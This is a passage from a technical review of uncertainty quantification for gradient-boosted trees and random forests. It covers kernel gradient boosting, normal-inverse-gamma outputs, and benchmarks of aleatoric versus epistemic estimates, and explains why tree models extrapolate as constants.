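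Malinin and colleagues tested the approach on synthetic data with two categorical features of nine values each. The data had 1,000 rows for every combination of values outside a heart-shaped region and none inside it. The virtual ensemble separated the empty combinations from the others perfectly, but its estimates of epistemic uncertainty were far lower than those of ten independent models. On real data, it was also somewhat less accurate than the full model because it averages in predictions from shorter versions of that model. Its root mean squared error on concrete strength was 5.37, against 5.11 for the full model.

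### Kernel gradient boosting

The proof behind Langevin boosting holds only in the limit of infinitely many trees and gives no rate of convergence. *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (Ustimenko, Beliakov and Prokhorenkova, 2022) starts instead from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel K(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at x and x′ vary together.

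Boosted trees have a natural kernel, K. For a single tree, the kernel value of two inputs in the same leaf is the total number of training rows divided by the number in that leaf. If the inputs are in different leaves, the value is 0. K is the average of these values over all possible trees. With the six houses and one threshold per tree, there are five possible trees. The two smallest houses share a leaf in four of them, and their kernel value is 1.54. The smallest and largest houses never share a leaf, so their kernel value is 0.

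To produce one member, the algorithm

1. draws a random function h by building trees with random thresholds, giving each leaf a random normal value with variance N divided by the leaf's number of rows, adding up the trees and dividing by the square root of their number;
2. subtracts σh from the training targets, where σ is a chosen scale, and adds a little random noise with variance δ²;
3. trains a boosted model with squared error and mild shrinkage on these new targets;
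4. adds σh back to the boosted model's predictions.

Suppose σh is +$30,000 for a house that sold for $280,000. The boosted model learns about $250,000, so the sum is about $280,000. In another member, σh is −$20,000 and the boosted model learns about $300,000, which gives the same sum. Wherever there are enough training rows, boosting cancels the random function and the members agree. The formula treats an empty leaf as if it held one row, so the leaf's random values have the largest possible variance, N, and no row inside it can correct them. The members therefore disagree most about combinations of feature values that are missing from the training data. The variance of their predictions is the epistemic uncertainty.

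Ustimenko and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many trees in both stages, the members are draws from the posterior of the Gaussian process. Its variance at an input x is

σ² [ K(x, x) − K(x, X) (K(X, X) + (δ²/σ²) I)⁻¹ K(X, x) ] + δ²

where X stands for the training inputs. The theorem requires squared-error loss, a finite set of candidate thresholds and trees that use the same threshold for all nodes at one depth, as CatBoost's do. It also requires enough randomness in the choice of thresholds and a small learning rate.

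Unlike the result for Langevin boosting, this one includes a convergence rate. Part of the bound on the expected error shrinks exponentially with the product of the learning rate and the number of trees, divided by N. The paper's synthetic test uses a learning rate of 0.3 and 900 boosted trees, so the product is only 270, and the bound may be weak for a table with tens of thousands of rows.

The variance formula doesn't use the targets, so villas and flats get the same epistemic uncertainty if the table covers them equally well. Yet an average of 100 noisy villa prices is less certain than an average of 100 flat prices that vary little. The kernel also gives every possible tree the same weight, so a useless column affects the result as much as the floor area does.

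The user sets the scale of the estimate by choosing σ and δ. Doubling both quadruples the variance and leaves the average prediction unchanged. Normally one would choose them by their likelihood, but this requires a sum over all possible trees. With 8 features, 64 thresholds per feature and a depth of 4, there are about 69 billion sequences of thresholds. Ustimenko and colleagues therefore fix both constants in advance and evaluate only how the method ranks inputs by uncertainty, which the scale does not affect.

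The members don't estimate a noise level either. To get one, Wizgall and colleagues train a second group of models on 90% of the rows and use its mean squared error on the other 10% as the aleatoric variance. This variance is the same for every input and includes errors of the fitted function as well as noise.

Kernel gradient boosting predicted more accurately than ensembles of Langevin models on most of the ten datasets. Its root mean squared error was 4.30 on concrete strength, against 5.10 for the ensembles, and 0.33 on energy use, against 0.54. Part of this gain may come from the loss function, because most of the competing results are for models that Malinin and colleagues trained on the normal negative log-likelihood, and learning the noise reduces accuracy.

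### Four outputs instead of several models

A single boosted model can also output an epistemic variance directly. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced the idea for neural networks, and Wizgall and colleagues apply it to NGBoost. The trees predict the four parameters μ, λ, α and β of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. (This β is unrelated to the inverse temperature.) Under this distribution, the noise variance is β/(α − 1) on average, and the true mean is distributed around μ with a variance that is smaller by the factor λ:

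- aleatoric = β / (α − 1)
- epistemic = β / (λ (α − 1))

With α = 3, β = 8 and λ = 4, the aleatoric part is 4 and the epistemic part is 1.

In an exact Bayesian calculation, each observation adds 1 to λ and 1/2 to α, a rule given in *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning. Suppose λ starts at 1, α at 2 and β at 1,600, and the sales have a variance of 1,600 around the expected price. After 4 sales, the aleatoric part is 1,600 and the epistemic part is 320. After 100 sales, the aleatoric part is still 1,600, but the epistemic part has fallen to 15.8.

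In a boosted model, λ is only an output that the trees adjust to lower a loss, and the loss hardly constrains it. For each row, training compares one observed target with the predicted distribution of targets, which is a Student's t distribution. Many combinations of λ and β give exactly the same t distribution. With α = 3, these four are indistinguishable:

| λ | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
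|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 |

The data can therefore determine the total uncertainty but not how it splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) notes the same degeneracy in neural networks.

Two extra terms in the loss settle the choice, and neither depends on the number of rows. One multiplies the size of the error, |y − μ|, by 2α + λ, which pushes λ down where errors are large. For normal noise with standard deviation s, the average error at the correct mean is about 0.8s, so the average push is proportional to s. A lower λ raises the epistemic estimate, so noisy regions appear poorly known. The other term pulls all four parameters towards fixed reference values, with λ = 1 everywhere. A tree sets its leaf values from the average gradient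 in each leaf, which can be the same for 4 rows as for 400.

In the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, the rank correlation between the method's epistemic and aleatoric estimates was 1.00. The two estimates ranked the inputs in practically the same order, so the epistemic estimate added almost no information.

### Confidence intervals from averaged boosting

Wager and colleagues could estimate the sampling variance of a forest's prediction because a forest averages trees that don't depend on each other. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (Fang, Tan and Hooker, 2025) estimates the sampling variance of predictions from a modified form of boosting.

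They build on a method by Zhou and Hooker called Boulevard, in which the model is the average of all trees so far, multiplied by the learning rate ε, instead of their sum. New trees still fit the residuals. Once the process settles, the average tree predicts the true value f minus the model's prediction F, so F = ε(f − F), which gives

F = f · ε/(1 + ε)

The model never recovers more than half of the signal. At a learning rate of 0.6, it predicts $112,500 for a house worth $300,000. Multiplying the prediction by 2.67 corrects this but also multiplies its random error.

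Fang and colleagues reduce the loss in two ways. The dropout version leaves out a random share of the earlier trees when it calculates the residuals for each new tree, so the new tree has more of the signal left to fit. With a learning rate of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.95, the model recovers 95% of the signal. As the dropout rate approaches 1, the method becomes a kind of random forest. The parallel version grows several trees per round and calculates each tree's residuals without the earlier trees in the same position. Its predictions need no rescaling.

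As the number of trees grows, both versions converge to a weighted sum of the training targets, Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ. The variance of such a sum is the noise variance s² times Σ wᵢ², and with enough rows the sum is approximately normal. This gives three kinds of 95% interval:

- A confidence interval for the true function: ± 1.96 s √(Σ wᵢ²)
- A prediction interval for a new target: ± 1.96 s √(1 + Σ wᵢ²)
- A reproduction interval for the prediction of a second model trained on a new table: ± 1.96 s √(2 Σ wᵢ²)

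If an input puts equal weight on 100 sales and s is $40,000, the confidence interval is ±$7,800, the prediction interval ±$78,800 and the reproduction interval ±$11,100. The confidence and prediction intervals come from variances of 16 and 1,616 (in squared thousands of dollars), which match the epistemic and total variances of the leaf with 100 sales.

The value of s comes from errors on held-out rows and is the same for every input. The intervals therefore widen where the weights fall on only a few rows, but not where the noise is larger.

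The theory assumes conditions that ordinary boosting violates. The thresholds must not depend on the targets, which can be achieved by refitting the leaf values on separate data. After some number of rounds, the tree structures must come from a fixed distribution. The true function must be continuous, and the leaves must shrink at a suitable rate. Fang and colleagues report good performance without enforcing these conditions.

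In a simulation with 30 models and 100 test points, most of the intervals reached their intended coverage, but the reproduction intervals did not, and the confidence intervals failed at some test points. A likely reason is that the formula accounts only for random error in the prediction, while trees also make systematic errors when they average over a slope. The prediction intervals did very well, but only after they were widened or narrowed based on their coverage on held-out rows.

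### Training and prediction costs

| Method | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten stochastic or Langevin models | Ten runs | Ten models |
| Virtual ensemble | One run | One model |
| Kernel gradient boosting | One run per member, plus the random trees | One model per member, plus the random trees |
| Normal-inverse-gamma boosting | One run with four outputs | One model with four outputs |
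| Averaged boosting with intervals | One run, plus a matrix calculation | One model, plus a small matrix product |

Kernel gradient boosting was the slowest of the tree methods that Wizgall and colleagues tested, with a median of 24 minutes per fit on tables of at most 4,771 training rows. It accounted for most of the 2,380 hours that their final fits took on ordinary processors. Part of this time goes to fitting the second group of models, which estimates the noise. Independent runs can be fitted in parallel on different machines, but the trees within a run must be built in order because each depends on the ones before it.

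The matrix calculation for averaged boosting normally takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of rows. Fang and colleagues approximate the matrix from a sample of s rows, so the time grows with n · s². For 10,000 rows and a sample of 200, this reduces the work by a factor of about 2,500.

### Do epistemic estimates help to find errors?

In 2020, Malinin and colleagues tested whether their uncertainty estimates were highest for the predictions with the largest errors. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well an uncertainty estimate ranks predictions by their error. A perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one scores 0. Ustimenko and colleagues later repeated the test with kernel gradient boosting. In the table, "ten models" means ten Langevin models.

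| Dataset | Total, one model | Total, ten models | Epistemic, ten models | Epistemic, virtual ensemble | Epistemic, kernel gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 32 | 33 | 9 | 13 | 31 |
| Protein | 48 | 50 | 29 | 12 | 35 |
| Kin8nm | 59 | 59 | 19 | 35 | 20 |
| Concrete | 41 | 42 | 27 | 25 | 37 |
| Energy | 56 | 56 | 31 | 54 | 60 |
| Wine | 32 | 32 | 19 | 9 | 37 |

With stochastic boosting, the scores for ranking errors on the power dataset were 8 for the epistemic estimate and 31 for the total. One would expect the total to do better, since large errors come from noise as well as from lack of knowledge. But the total variance from ten models ranked errors barely better than that from a single model. Malinin and colleagues explain that a boosted model already combines many trees, so averaging ten such models changes little. They also found that the epistemic estimates were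 far smaller than the aleatoric ones in their synthetic tests. If two inputs have aleatoric variances of 4 and 9 and epistemic variances of 0.3 and 0.1, adding the epistemic part leaves their order unchanged. The epistemic estimates were more useful for recognising inputs from a different dataset.

A higher score in this test does not necessarily mean a better epistemic estimate. The spread of random forests scored 42 on concrete strength, 40 on protein and 33 on Kin8nm, well above the epistemic estimates from ten Langevin models. Part of a forest's spread is noise, which probably helps it find errors. A similar effect may explain why the virtual ensemble did better than ten independent models on Kin8nm and Energy. Its members still differ where training is unfinished, and errors there also tend to be large.

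Kernel gradient boosting scored higher than both kinds of independent ensemble on nine of the ten datasets, all but naval, where it scored 35 against 55 and 56. On the power dataset it did about as well as the total variance of the other methods, even though its theoretical variance depends only on where the training rows lie. On Kin8nm it scored only 20, compared with 59 for a single model's total variance.

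## How well do the estimates match the true split?

A table of house sales contains only one price per sale, so if a model predicts $290,000 and the house sells for $330,000, nobody can see how much of the $40,000 error was noise and how much came from a wrong estimate of the average price. Held-out sales can show whether the total uncertainty is about right, but they show little about the split, because a model can count the same variance as aleatoric or epistemic without changing the total.

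Some researchers generate the targets themselves, so that they know the function and the noise. Others remove part of the training data and check whether the epistemic estimate rises where rows are missing. Still others use datasets in which several people labelled the same input. All of them need a definition of the correct epistemic uncertainty, and they disagree about what it should be.

### Competing definitions

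Let f̂(x) be the prediction that the user receives and f*(x) the value of the true function. Many functions remain plausible given the data, and their values at x have a mean m(x) and a variance σ_f²(x). For squared error, the main candidates for the epistemic uncertainty are:

- **Posterior variance:** σ_f²(x), the spread of the plausible functions.
- **Regret:** (f̂(x) − f*(x))², the extra error from using the model instead of the true function.
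- **Posterior risk:** the average of (f̂(x) − f(x))² over all plausible functions f.

The epistemic term in the law of total variance is an estimate of the posterior variance. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, judge estimates by the regret. Wizgall and colleagues propose the posterior risk, which combines the two ideas. To see how, write f̂ − f as (f̂ − m) + (m − f), square it and average over the plausible functions. The cross term vanishes because m is the average of f, so

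posterior risk = σ_f² + (f̂ − m)²

The second term is large when the model is far from the best prediction that the data allow.

The definitions can differ enormously. Take again the ensemble of trees with a single threshold at 1,900 square feet, now trained on a thousand sales. All members predict about $250,000 for a house of 1,200 square feet, although such houses sell for $200,000 on average. With so many sales, the plausible functions at this size differ by only about $2,000, and so do the members' predictions. For the converted windmill, by contrast, the table has no similar sales, and the plausible values have a standard deviation of $60,000 around $300,000. The model happens to predict $300,000, and the true average is $303,000. In squared thousands of dollars:

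| | Small house | Windmill |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior variance | 4 | 3,600 |
| Regret | 2,500 | 9 |
| Posterior risk | 2,504 | 3,600 |

Only the posterior risk is high for both the small house and the windmill. The posterior variance does not include the $50,000 error that all ensemble members share on the small house. The regret is tiny for the windmill because the prediction happened to be good, but a lender would be unwise to rely on it.

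The small house's 2,500 is epistemic or aleatoric depending on what "reducible" means. More sales would not remove this error, but deeper trees would. Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, count such bias as aleatoric because it is irreducible within the chosen model. If the noise variance is 1,600, this gives 4,100 aleatoric and 4 epistemic. Under the posterior risk, the same prediction has 1,600 aleatoric and 2,504 epistemic. The total is 4,104 either way, so no test of the total can distinguish the two splits.

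A fourth definition averages the regret over all the tables one could have collected, with the model retrained on each. For a random forest, this average is the sampling variance plus the squared bias. According to Paplhám and colleagues, Jiménez and colleagues (2026) retrained models on many datasets from a known synthetic process. The uncertainty methods they tested captured only part of the variance between the retrained models and none of the models' bias.

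### A benchmark with known answers

The benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues uses the input columns of 13 public datasets, including concrete strength, diamonds and white wine. Each has between 4 and 21 columns. The original targets play no role. To create a task, the researchers

1. choose a prior distribution over functions and draw one function from it, which becomes the true function;
2. add normal noise, with a variance that they have fixed for every input, to get the training targets;
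3. work out which functions remain plausible under the same prior, given these training rows, and store 1,000 of them;
4. compare each method's estimates with the true values on up to 1,500 rows that never appear in training.

The true function is drawn from the same prior that determines which functions are plausible, so the posterior is correct by design. As a check, the central 90% of the stored values contained the true value at 90% of the points.

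Suppose the noise variance at some row is 0.22, and the values of the plausible functions there have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If a method predicts 0.6, its correct aleatoric uncertainty is 0.22 and its correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.2² + (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.13. If it predicts 0.3 instead, its correct aleatoric uncertainty is still 0.22, but its correct epistemic uncertainty is 0.04.

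The true functions come from three priors: a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 regression trees as in heteroscedastic BART, and a small neural network with random weights. The noise is constant, rises smoothly in one direction, peaks in two regions, or jumps at a boundary. The training rows either cover the whole range of the inputs or leave out the outermost fifth. This gives 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 conditions, each with ten random repetitions. The training tables have between 336 and 4,771 rows, and the average noise variance is between 0.2 and 0.5 times the variance of the function.

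The main score is Spearman's rank correlation between the estimated and true uncertainty of the evaluation rows. It is 1 if both put the rows in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Average correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is probably easier to rank because the error on each training row carries some information about the noise level, whereas the training data contain no direct measure of epistemic uncertainty.

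Three methods led the epistemic ranking whichever prior had generated the function:

- an exact Gaussian process;
- a variational Gaussian process, which approximates the exact calculation and uses a second process for the noise;
- a neural network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process, with an additional output for the noise.

The neural network's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the true epistemic uncertainty. Two other neural-network methods, including the network version of normal-inverse-gamma regression, came last under every prior.

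The benchmark includes four tree methods, all based on boosting: ensembles of NGBoost models, NGBoost with normal-inverse-gamma outputs, ensembles of CatBoost models trained by Langevin boosting, and kernel gradient boosting. The table shows each family's average rank for epistemic uncertainty among 17 methods, where 1 is best. "Own prior" means the true functions came from the prior most like the family, which for trees is the sum of regression trees.

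| Family | Own prior | Other priors |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process methods | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Boosted trees | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| Neural networks | 9.1 | 9.8 |

Trees gained almost four places in the ranking when the true function had steps, as tree predictions do, but even then they ranked well behind the Gaussian processes. So how far their overall ranking carries over to real tables depends partly on how often real relationships have such steps. Otherwise, the ranking of methods hardly changed with the type of noise or the coverage of the training rows.

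Some of the trees' disadvantage may come from the small groups of boosted models in the benchmark, which have 5 to 25 members. The sample variance of ten normal draws has a relative standard deviation of √(2/9), or 47%, so an epistemic estimate from ten members is noisy. For neural networks, Wizgall and colleagues estimate that this noise alone limits the rank correlation to about 0.7 with ten members, compared with 0.97 with 128. A Gaussian process calculates its variance from a formula, so it has no such noise.

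The exact Gaussian process and kernel gradient boosting both assume the same noise level everywhere, so they cannot rank inputs by aleatoric uncertainty. The other two leading methods estimate a noise level for each input.

Rank correlation ignores scale, so a method can score a perfect 1 even if its epistemic variances are all a hundred times too small. Adding such variances to the noise variance would hardly change a prediction interval. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which used only functions from Gaussian processes and seven test datasets, Wizgall and colleagues also compared the sizes of the estimates. Many methods underestimated epistemic uncertainty and overestimated aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric estimates of normal-inverse-gamma boosting clearly failed. Most epistemic estimates followed the posterior variance more closely than the squared distance between the model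 and the best prediction. One would expect this if the ensemble members share a bias and the fitted noise level absorbs it, as in the example of the small house.

Kernel gradient boosting and groups of NGBoost models were among the better epistemic methods in that version, which did not include the three methods that now lead. Nearly all methods predicted the targets about equally well, so a user could not have identified the better uncertainty estimates by comparing prediction errors.

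### Entangled estimates

If a method's epistemic and aleatoric estimates rank the inputs in almost the same order, the split adds little information beyond the total uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested a wide range of estimators on the image collection ImageNet and concluded that no existing approach produced a disentangled pair of estimates. On standard image benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78, which they took as a sign that both measured the same thing.

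A high correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates can be correct, because the true uncertainties are correlated too. Suppose a table contains 100 villas with a noise variance of 6,400 and 100 flats with a noise variance of 400. The average villa price then has a variance of 64 and the average flat price a variance of 4, so a correct epistemic estimate is higher for villas. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the two uncertainties can also rise together if a model errs mostly on ambiguous inputs.

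Wizgall and colleagues compare the correlation between a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates with the correlation between the true values. The true values are the same for all methods when uncertainty is defined by the posterior variance, but they include each method's own errors when it is defined by the posterior risk or the regret.

| Method | Between the estimates | Truth, posterior variance | Truth, posterior risk | Truth, regret |
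|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-inverse-gamma boosting | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Langevin boosting, group of CatBoost models | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Group of NGBoost models | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The aleatoric and epistemic estimates from normal-inverse-gamma boosting are far too entangled under every definition. The ratio between them, the model's output λ, varied so little that both estimates ranked the inputs in the same order.

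For the other two methods, the result depends on the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Groups of NGBoost models give aleatoric and epistemic estimates that are less correlated than the true values if epistemic uncertainty means posterior variance, but more correlated if it means posterior risk. With Langevin boosting, the correlation exceeds the true one by 0.10 under posterior variance and by 0.38 under posterior risk. Langevin boosting may entangle the two uncertainties more strongly because CatBoost, unlike NGBoost, uses the same trees for the mean and the noise.

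Langevin boosting also became more entangled where training data were missing. Under the posterior variance, its excess was 0.04 when the training rows covered the whole input range and 0.16 when they left out the outermost fifth. In that fifth, the epistemic estimate should rise because rows are missing, not because of noise.

A low correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates doesn't prove that the split is good. Random epistemic estimates would have about zero correlation with both the aleatoric estimates and the true epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble with very few members comes close to this, because sampling error weakens both correlations. The correlation of 0.33 for NGBoost ensembles may therefore partly reflect noisy estimates. Comparing each estimate with the true value of the quantity it estimates avoids this problem, but requires knowing the true values.

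### Withholding training data

On real data, one can at least check whether the estimates move in the right direction. Pasini and colleagues trained one model on all the training data and another with part of it removed, then compared the two. For inputs like the removed rows, the epistemic estimate should rise and the aleatoric estimate should stay the same.

They used weekly demand for industrial gas in 29 time series over seven years, divided into groups with low, medium and high variability. In the experiment they describe in most detail, they removed 98% of the training rows from the medium group. They tested a random forest, two kinds of neural-network ensemble and a neural network with normal-inverse-gamma outputs. Their indicator is

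I = −ln(1 + σ_a/σ_e)

where σ_a and σ_e are the aleatoric and epistemic standard deviations. It approaches zero as the epistemic part grows. If σ_a is 40 and σ_e rises from 10 to 20, the indicator rises from −1.61 to −1.10. It would also rise if σ_a fell, so the aleatoric estimate needs a separate check.

After the removal, all four methods made larger errors on the medium group, while their aleatoric estimates hardly changed. The indicator rose significantly for the forest and the two ensembles, but not for the normal-inverse-gamma network. When the methods were trained on all the data, each one's intervals contained between 94% and 96% of the real targets, close to the intended 95.65%. The coverage of the total uncertainty therefore did not reveal that one of the splits did not work.

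Across eight variants of the experiment on real and synthetic data, the two neural-network ensembles passed almost every time. The forest failed when the removed rows came from the group with high variability. Noise alone makes a forest's trees disagree, which may make the effect of missing rows harder to see in that group. All the methods had difficulty when the removed rows came from the group with low variability. Removing all of a group's rows instead of 98% made little difference, perhaps because similar rows in the other groups still supported the predictions.

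This test needs no artificial targets, and it is the only one here that includes a random forest. But it can show only whether an estimate rises, not whether it rises by the right amount. A model could pass even if its epistemic standard deviation rose from $1,000 to $2,000 when it should have risen from $10,000 to $60,000.

### Are two parts enough?

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), Bickford Smith and colleagues object that the aleatoric-epistemic split is too coarse to capture all the quantities researchers want to measure. They argue that the decision at hand should determine how uncertainty is defined.

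An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can include reducible uncertainty about the noise level. The variational Gaussian process in the benchmark estimates the logarithm of the noise variance, with mean m_g and variance v_g, and uses exp(m_g + v_g/2) as the aleatoric uncertainty. If exp(m_g) is 1,600 and v_g is 0.5 because the region has few rows, the reported value is about 2,050. With plenty of data, v_g would shrink towards zero and the value would fall towards 1,600, so more than a fifth of the reported aleatoric uncertainty is reducible.

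The epistemic part also combines two kinds of error. Wizgall and colleagues divide it into estimation error, the gap between the fitted model and the best model of its kind, and approximation error, the gap between that best model and the optimal prediction. Almost all of the 2,504 for the small house is approximation error, because no tree with a single threshold at 1,900 square feet can predict its price correctly. In a test with two Gaussian processes, one with the correct kernel and one limited to straight lines, the estimation error shrank as the number of rows grew. The approximation error stayed about the same and was much larger for the linear model.

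Wizgall and colleagues keep the two-way split despite these complications, but define it relative to a loss function. Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues (2025), in *From risk to uncertainty*, likewise derive aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by splitting the expected loss at a single input. The size of a house's aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on the loss. For normal noise with a standard deviation σ of $40,000, it is 1,600 (in squared thousands of dollars) under squared error and σ/√π, or about $22,600, under the continuous ranked probability score.

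### Judging an estimate by the decision it supports

Paplhám and colleagues also keep the two parts, but ask which decision each one should inform. If a model may decline to make a prediction, a lender who wants to avoid large losses should decline the inputs with the highest total uncertainty. A lender who can pass difficult cases to a human valuer may instead want to decline the inputs with the highest regret, where the model falls furthest short of the best possible prediction.

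Their evaluation sorts the inputs by a method's epistemic estimate and accepts them starting with the lowest. It calculates the average regret at each share of accepted inputs, then averages these values over all shares. On the resulting scale, 0 is a perfect order and 1 is a random one.

Paplhám and colleagues prove that if a user limits both the average error and the average regret of the accepted predictions, the best score for choosing inputs has the form

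(1 − λ) · aleatoric + λ · epistemic

with λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½, it ranks inputs by total uncertainty, and at λ = 1 by epistemic uncertainty alone. Suppose a villa has an aleatoric variance of 6,400 and an epistemic variance of 100, while a remote cottage has 1,600 and 900. The lender should decline the villa first if λ is below about 0.86 and the cottage first if it is above.

The theorem also lets us test the split by checking, for each λ, whether some weighted sum of a method's two estimates ranks the inputs in the same order as the true score. Unlike the correlation between the estimates, this test does not penalise a method when noise and regret rise together in the data.

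Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on image datasets with several human labels per image, using the share of people who chose each label as an approximation of the true probabilities. They compared fourteen methods on regret and on two common substitutes for it: how well a method detects unfamiliar inputs and how well it chooses which inputs to label next. The rankings on the substitutes were largely different from the ranking on regret, and some of the best methods on one criterion were among the worst on another. Each ranking was stable when they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, so chance does not explain the disagreement.

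The theory predicts such a disagreement. The best possible score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio of their density to that of the training inputs, which doesn't depend on the target. A region can be rare in the training data even though the function there is simple and the model predicts it well. In the benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues, too, the epistemic ranking of methods matched their ranking in a test with red and white wines only when the red wines lay further from the training data.

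## Why does a tree model predict a constant outside its training range?

The regression tree for the six houses puts every house above 1,900 square feet in one leaf, which has no upper limit. It therefore predicts $390,000 for the largest house in the table, which has 2,200 square feet, and the same price for a house of 10,000 square feet. Random forests and boosted models also predict a constant outside the training range, and their uncertainty estimates are constant there too.

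### The argument in four steps

1. A tree takes its thresholds from the training rows. In a random forest the candidates are the midpoints between neighbouring values, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes. A threshold beyond the largest value would leave all the rows on one side and improve nothing, so the search never selects one.
2. All thresholds on a feature therefore lie between its smallest training value, a, and its largest, b. For an input above b, the answer to every test "is the value at most t?" is no, just as it is for b itself.
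3. The input takes the same branch as b at every node that tests this feature. If its other features stay the same, it also takes the same branches everywhere else and ends in the same leaf.
4. This holds for every tree, so the sum or average of the leaf values cannot change either.

The same reasoning applies below a. For a model F with several features, it gives

F(x) = F(x′), where xⱼ′ = min(max(xⱼ, aⱼ), bⱼ)

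In words, one can replace every value outside its training range with the nearest end of that range, and the prediction stays the same.

A tree predicts a constant outside its training range no matter how it chooses thresholds inside that range. The forests in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* draw each threshold at random, but always between two training rows. Wang and colleagues point out that standard implementations of BART never sample a threshold beyond the training range. Mondrian trees are an exception, because a distant input can branch off into a leaf of its own. *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters* (Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh, 2015) uses them for regression.

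The argument covers every quantity that a model computes from its leaves:

- The log σ of NGBoost or CatBoost is a sum of leaf values, so the predicted noise is constant.
- A quantile forest weights the training rows by the leaves they share with the input, so the whole predicted distribution is constant. IBUG's neighbours are the same for the same reason.
- The infinitesimal jackknife uses the trees' predictions and their bootstrap samples, so the estimated sampling variance is constant.
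- If every member's prediction is constant, the variance across members is constant too.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) describes the same behaviour for NGBoost, quantile forests and LightGBM's quantile models.

*Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), for example, uses a random forest to predict a planet's radius from properties such as the temperature of its star. The researchers varied one input at a time. For the planet TOI-163 b, the predicted radius was the same at every stellar temperature below 4,500 K, including temperatures outside the training range.

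### A worked example

Suppose y = 2x plus noise with variance 1, and the training rows have x between 0 and 10. An ensemble has three members, and each estimates the noise variance correctly. The last leaf of one member starts at x = 9, so it averages the targets between x = 9 and x = 10 and predicts 19. The last leaves of the other two start at 9.4 and 9.7 and predict 19.4 and 19.7.

The mean of the three predictions is 19.37. Their variance is 0.082, so the epistemic standard deviation is 0.29. The total variance is 1.082, and the 95% interval is 19.37 ± 2.04. These numbers hold for every x above 9.7:

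| x | True mean | Predicted mean | Epistemic standard deviation | 95% interval | New targets inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 19.6 | 19.37 | 0.29 | 17.33 to 21.41 | 95% |
| 10 | 20 | 19.37 | 0.29 | 17.33 to 21.41 | 92% |
| 11 | 22 | 19.37 | 0.29 | 17.33 to 21.41 | 28% |
| 12 | 24 | 19.37 | 0.29 | 17.33 to 21.41 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 40 | 19.37 | 0.29 | 17.33 to 21.41 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 19.37 | 0.29 | 17.33 to 21.41 | 0% |

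The epistemic estimate stops changing at x = 9.7, before the training data end, and is constant for all larger x. The estimated uncertainty is exactly the same at x = 9.8, where training data are plentiful, as at x = 20, where the true mean lies about 20 standard deviations from the prediction.

More training rows between 0 and 10 allow narrower leaves, which reduce the epistemic uncertainty estimate further. If the last leaves start at 9.9, 9.94 and 9.97, the members predict 19.9, 19.94 and 19.97 at x = 20. The epistemic standard deviation there falls from 0.29 to 0.029, but the error is still about 20.

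A constant can be a reasonable guess outside the training range. Beyond a certain size, for example, extra floor area may add little to the price of a house. But the training data can't show whether the price levels off, and a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would include that doubt. Every tree in an ensemble extrapolates with a horizontal line, so the trees' disagreement measures only how much their predictions differ at the edge of the data.

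BART can understate epistemic uncertainty outside its training range. Wang and colleagues argue that a BART model should ideally fall back on its prior far from the data. For house prices between $200,000 and $400,000, the default prior gives the sum of all 200 trees a standard deviation of about $50,000. This would be the epistemic uncertainty about a distant input if every tree had a threshold between that input and the data. Because no thresholds lie beyond the edge of the training data, the model's estimate of this uncertainty stays the same as for the largest houses in the data.

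### Other features still have an effect

The prediction is constant only in the feature that is outside its training range. Suppose y = x₁ · x₂ and both features run from 0 to 10 in training. At x₁ = 20, the prediction still rises with x₂, but it is roughly 10 · x₂, as at the edge of the training range, instead of the true 20 · x₂. For x₂ = 3, the model predicts about 30 when the true value is 60. Its estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty also vary with x₂ as they do at x₁ = 10.

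When calendar year is an input column, every forecast is an extrapolation. A tree model trained on data through 2025 treats 2026 and 2036 as if they were 2025, so any difference between its forecasts for those years comes from the other columns.

The epistemic estimate for a distant input may still be high. Suppose the hangar has 100,000 square feet and no bedrooms, and the smallest number of bedrooms in the table is one. The model treats it as a house of 2,200 square feet with one bedroom. If no large house in the table has so few bedrooms, the ensemble members may disagree about that combination, and they would then disagree by the same amount about the hangar. The estimate would be the same for a hangar of 10,000 square feet, since it doesn't depend on how far the input is outside the training range.

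Malinin and colleagues saw this pattern in a classification test with three spiral-shaped classes. Sectors of high uncertainty stretched outwards from the data. The researchers explain that the models' behaviour at the boundary continues into the outer regions.

### How far the output can go

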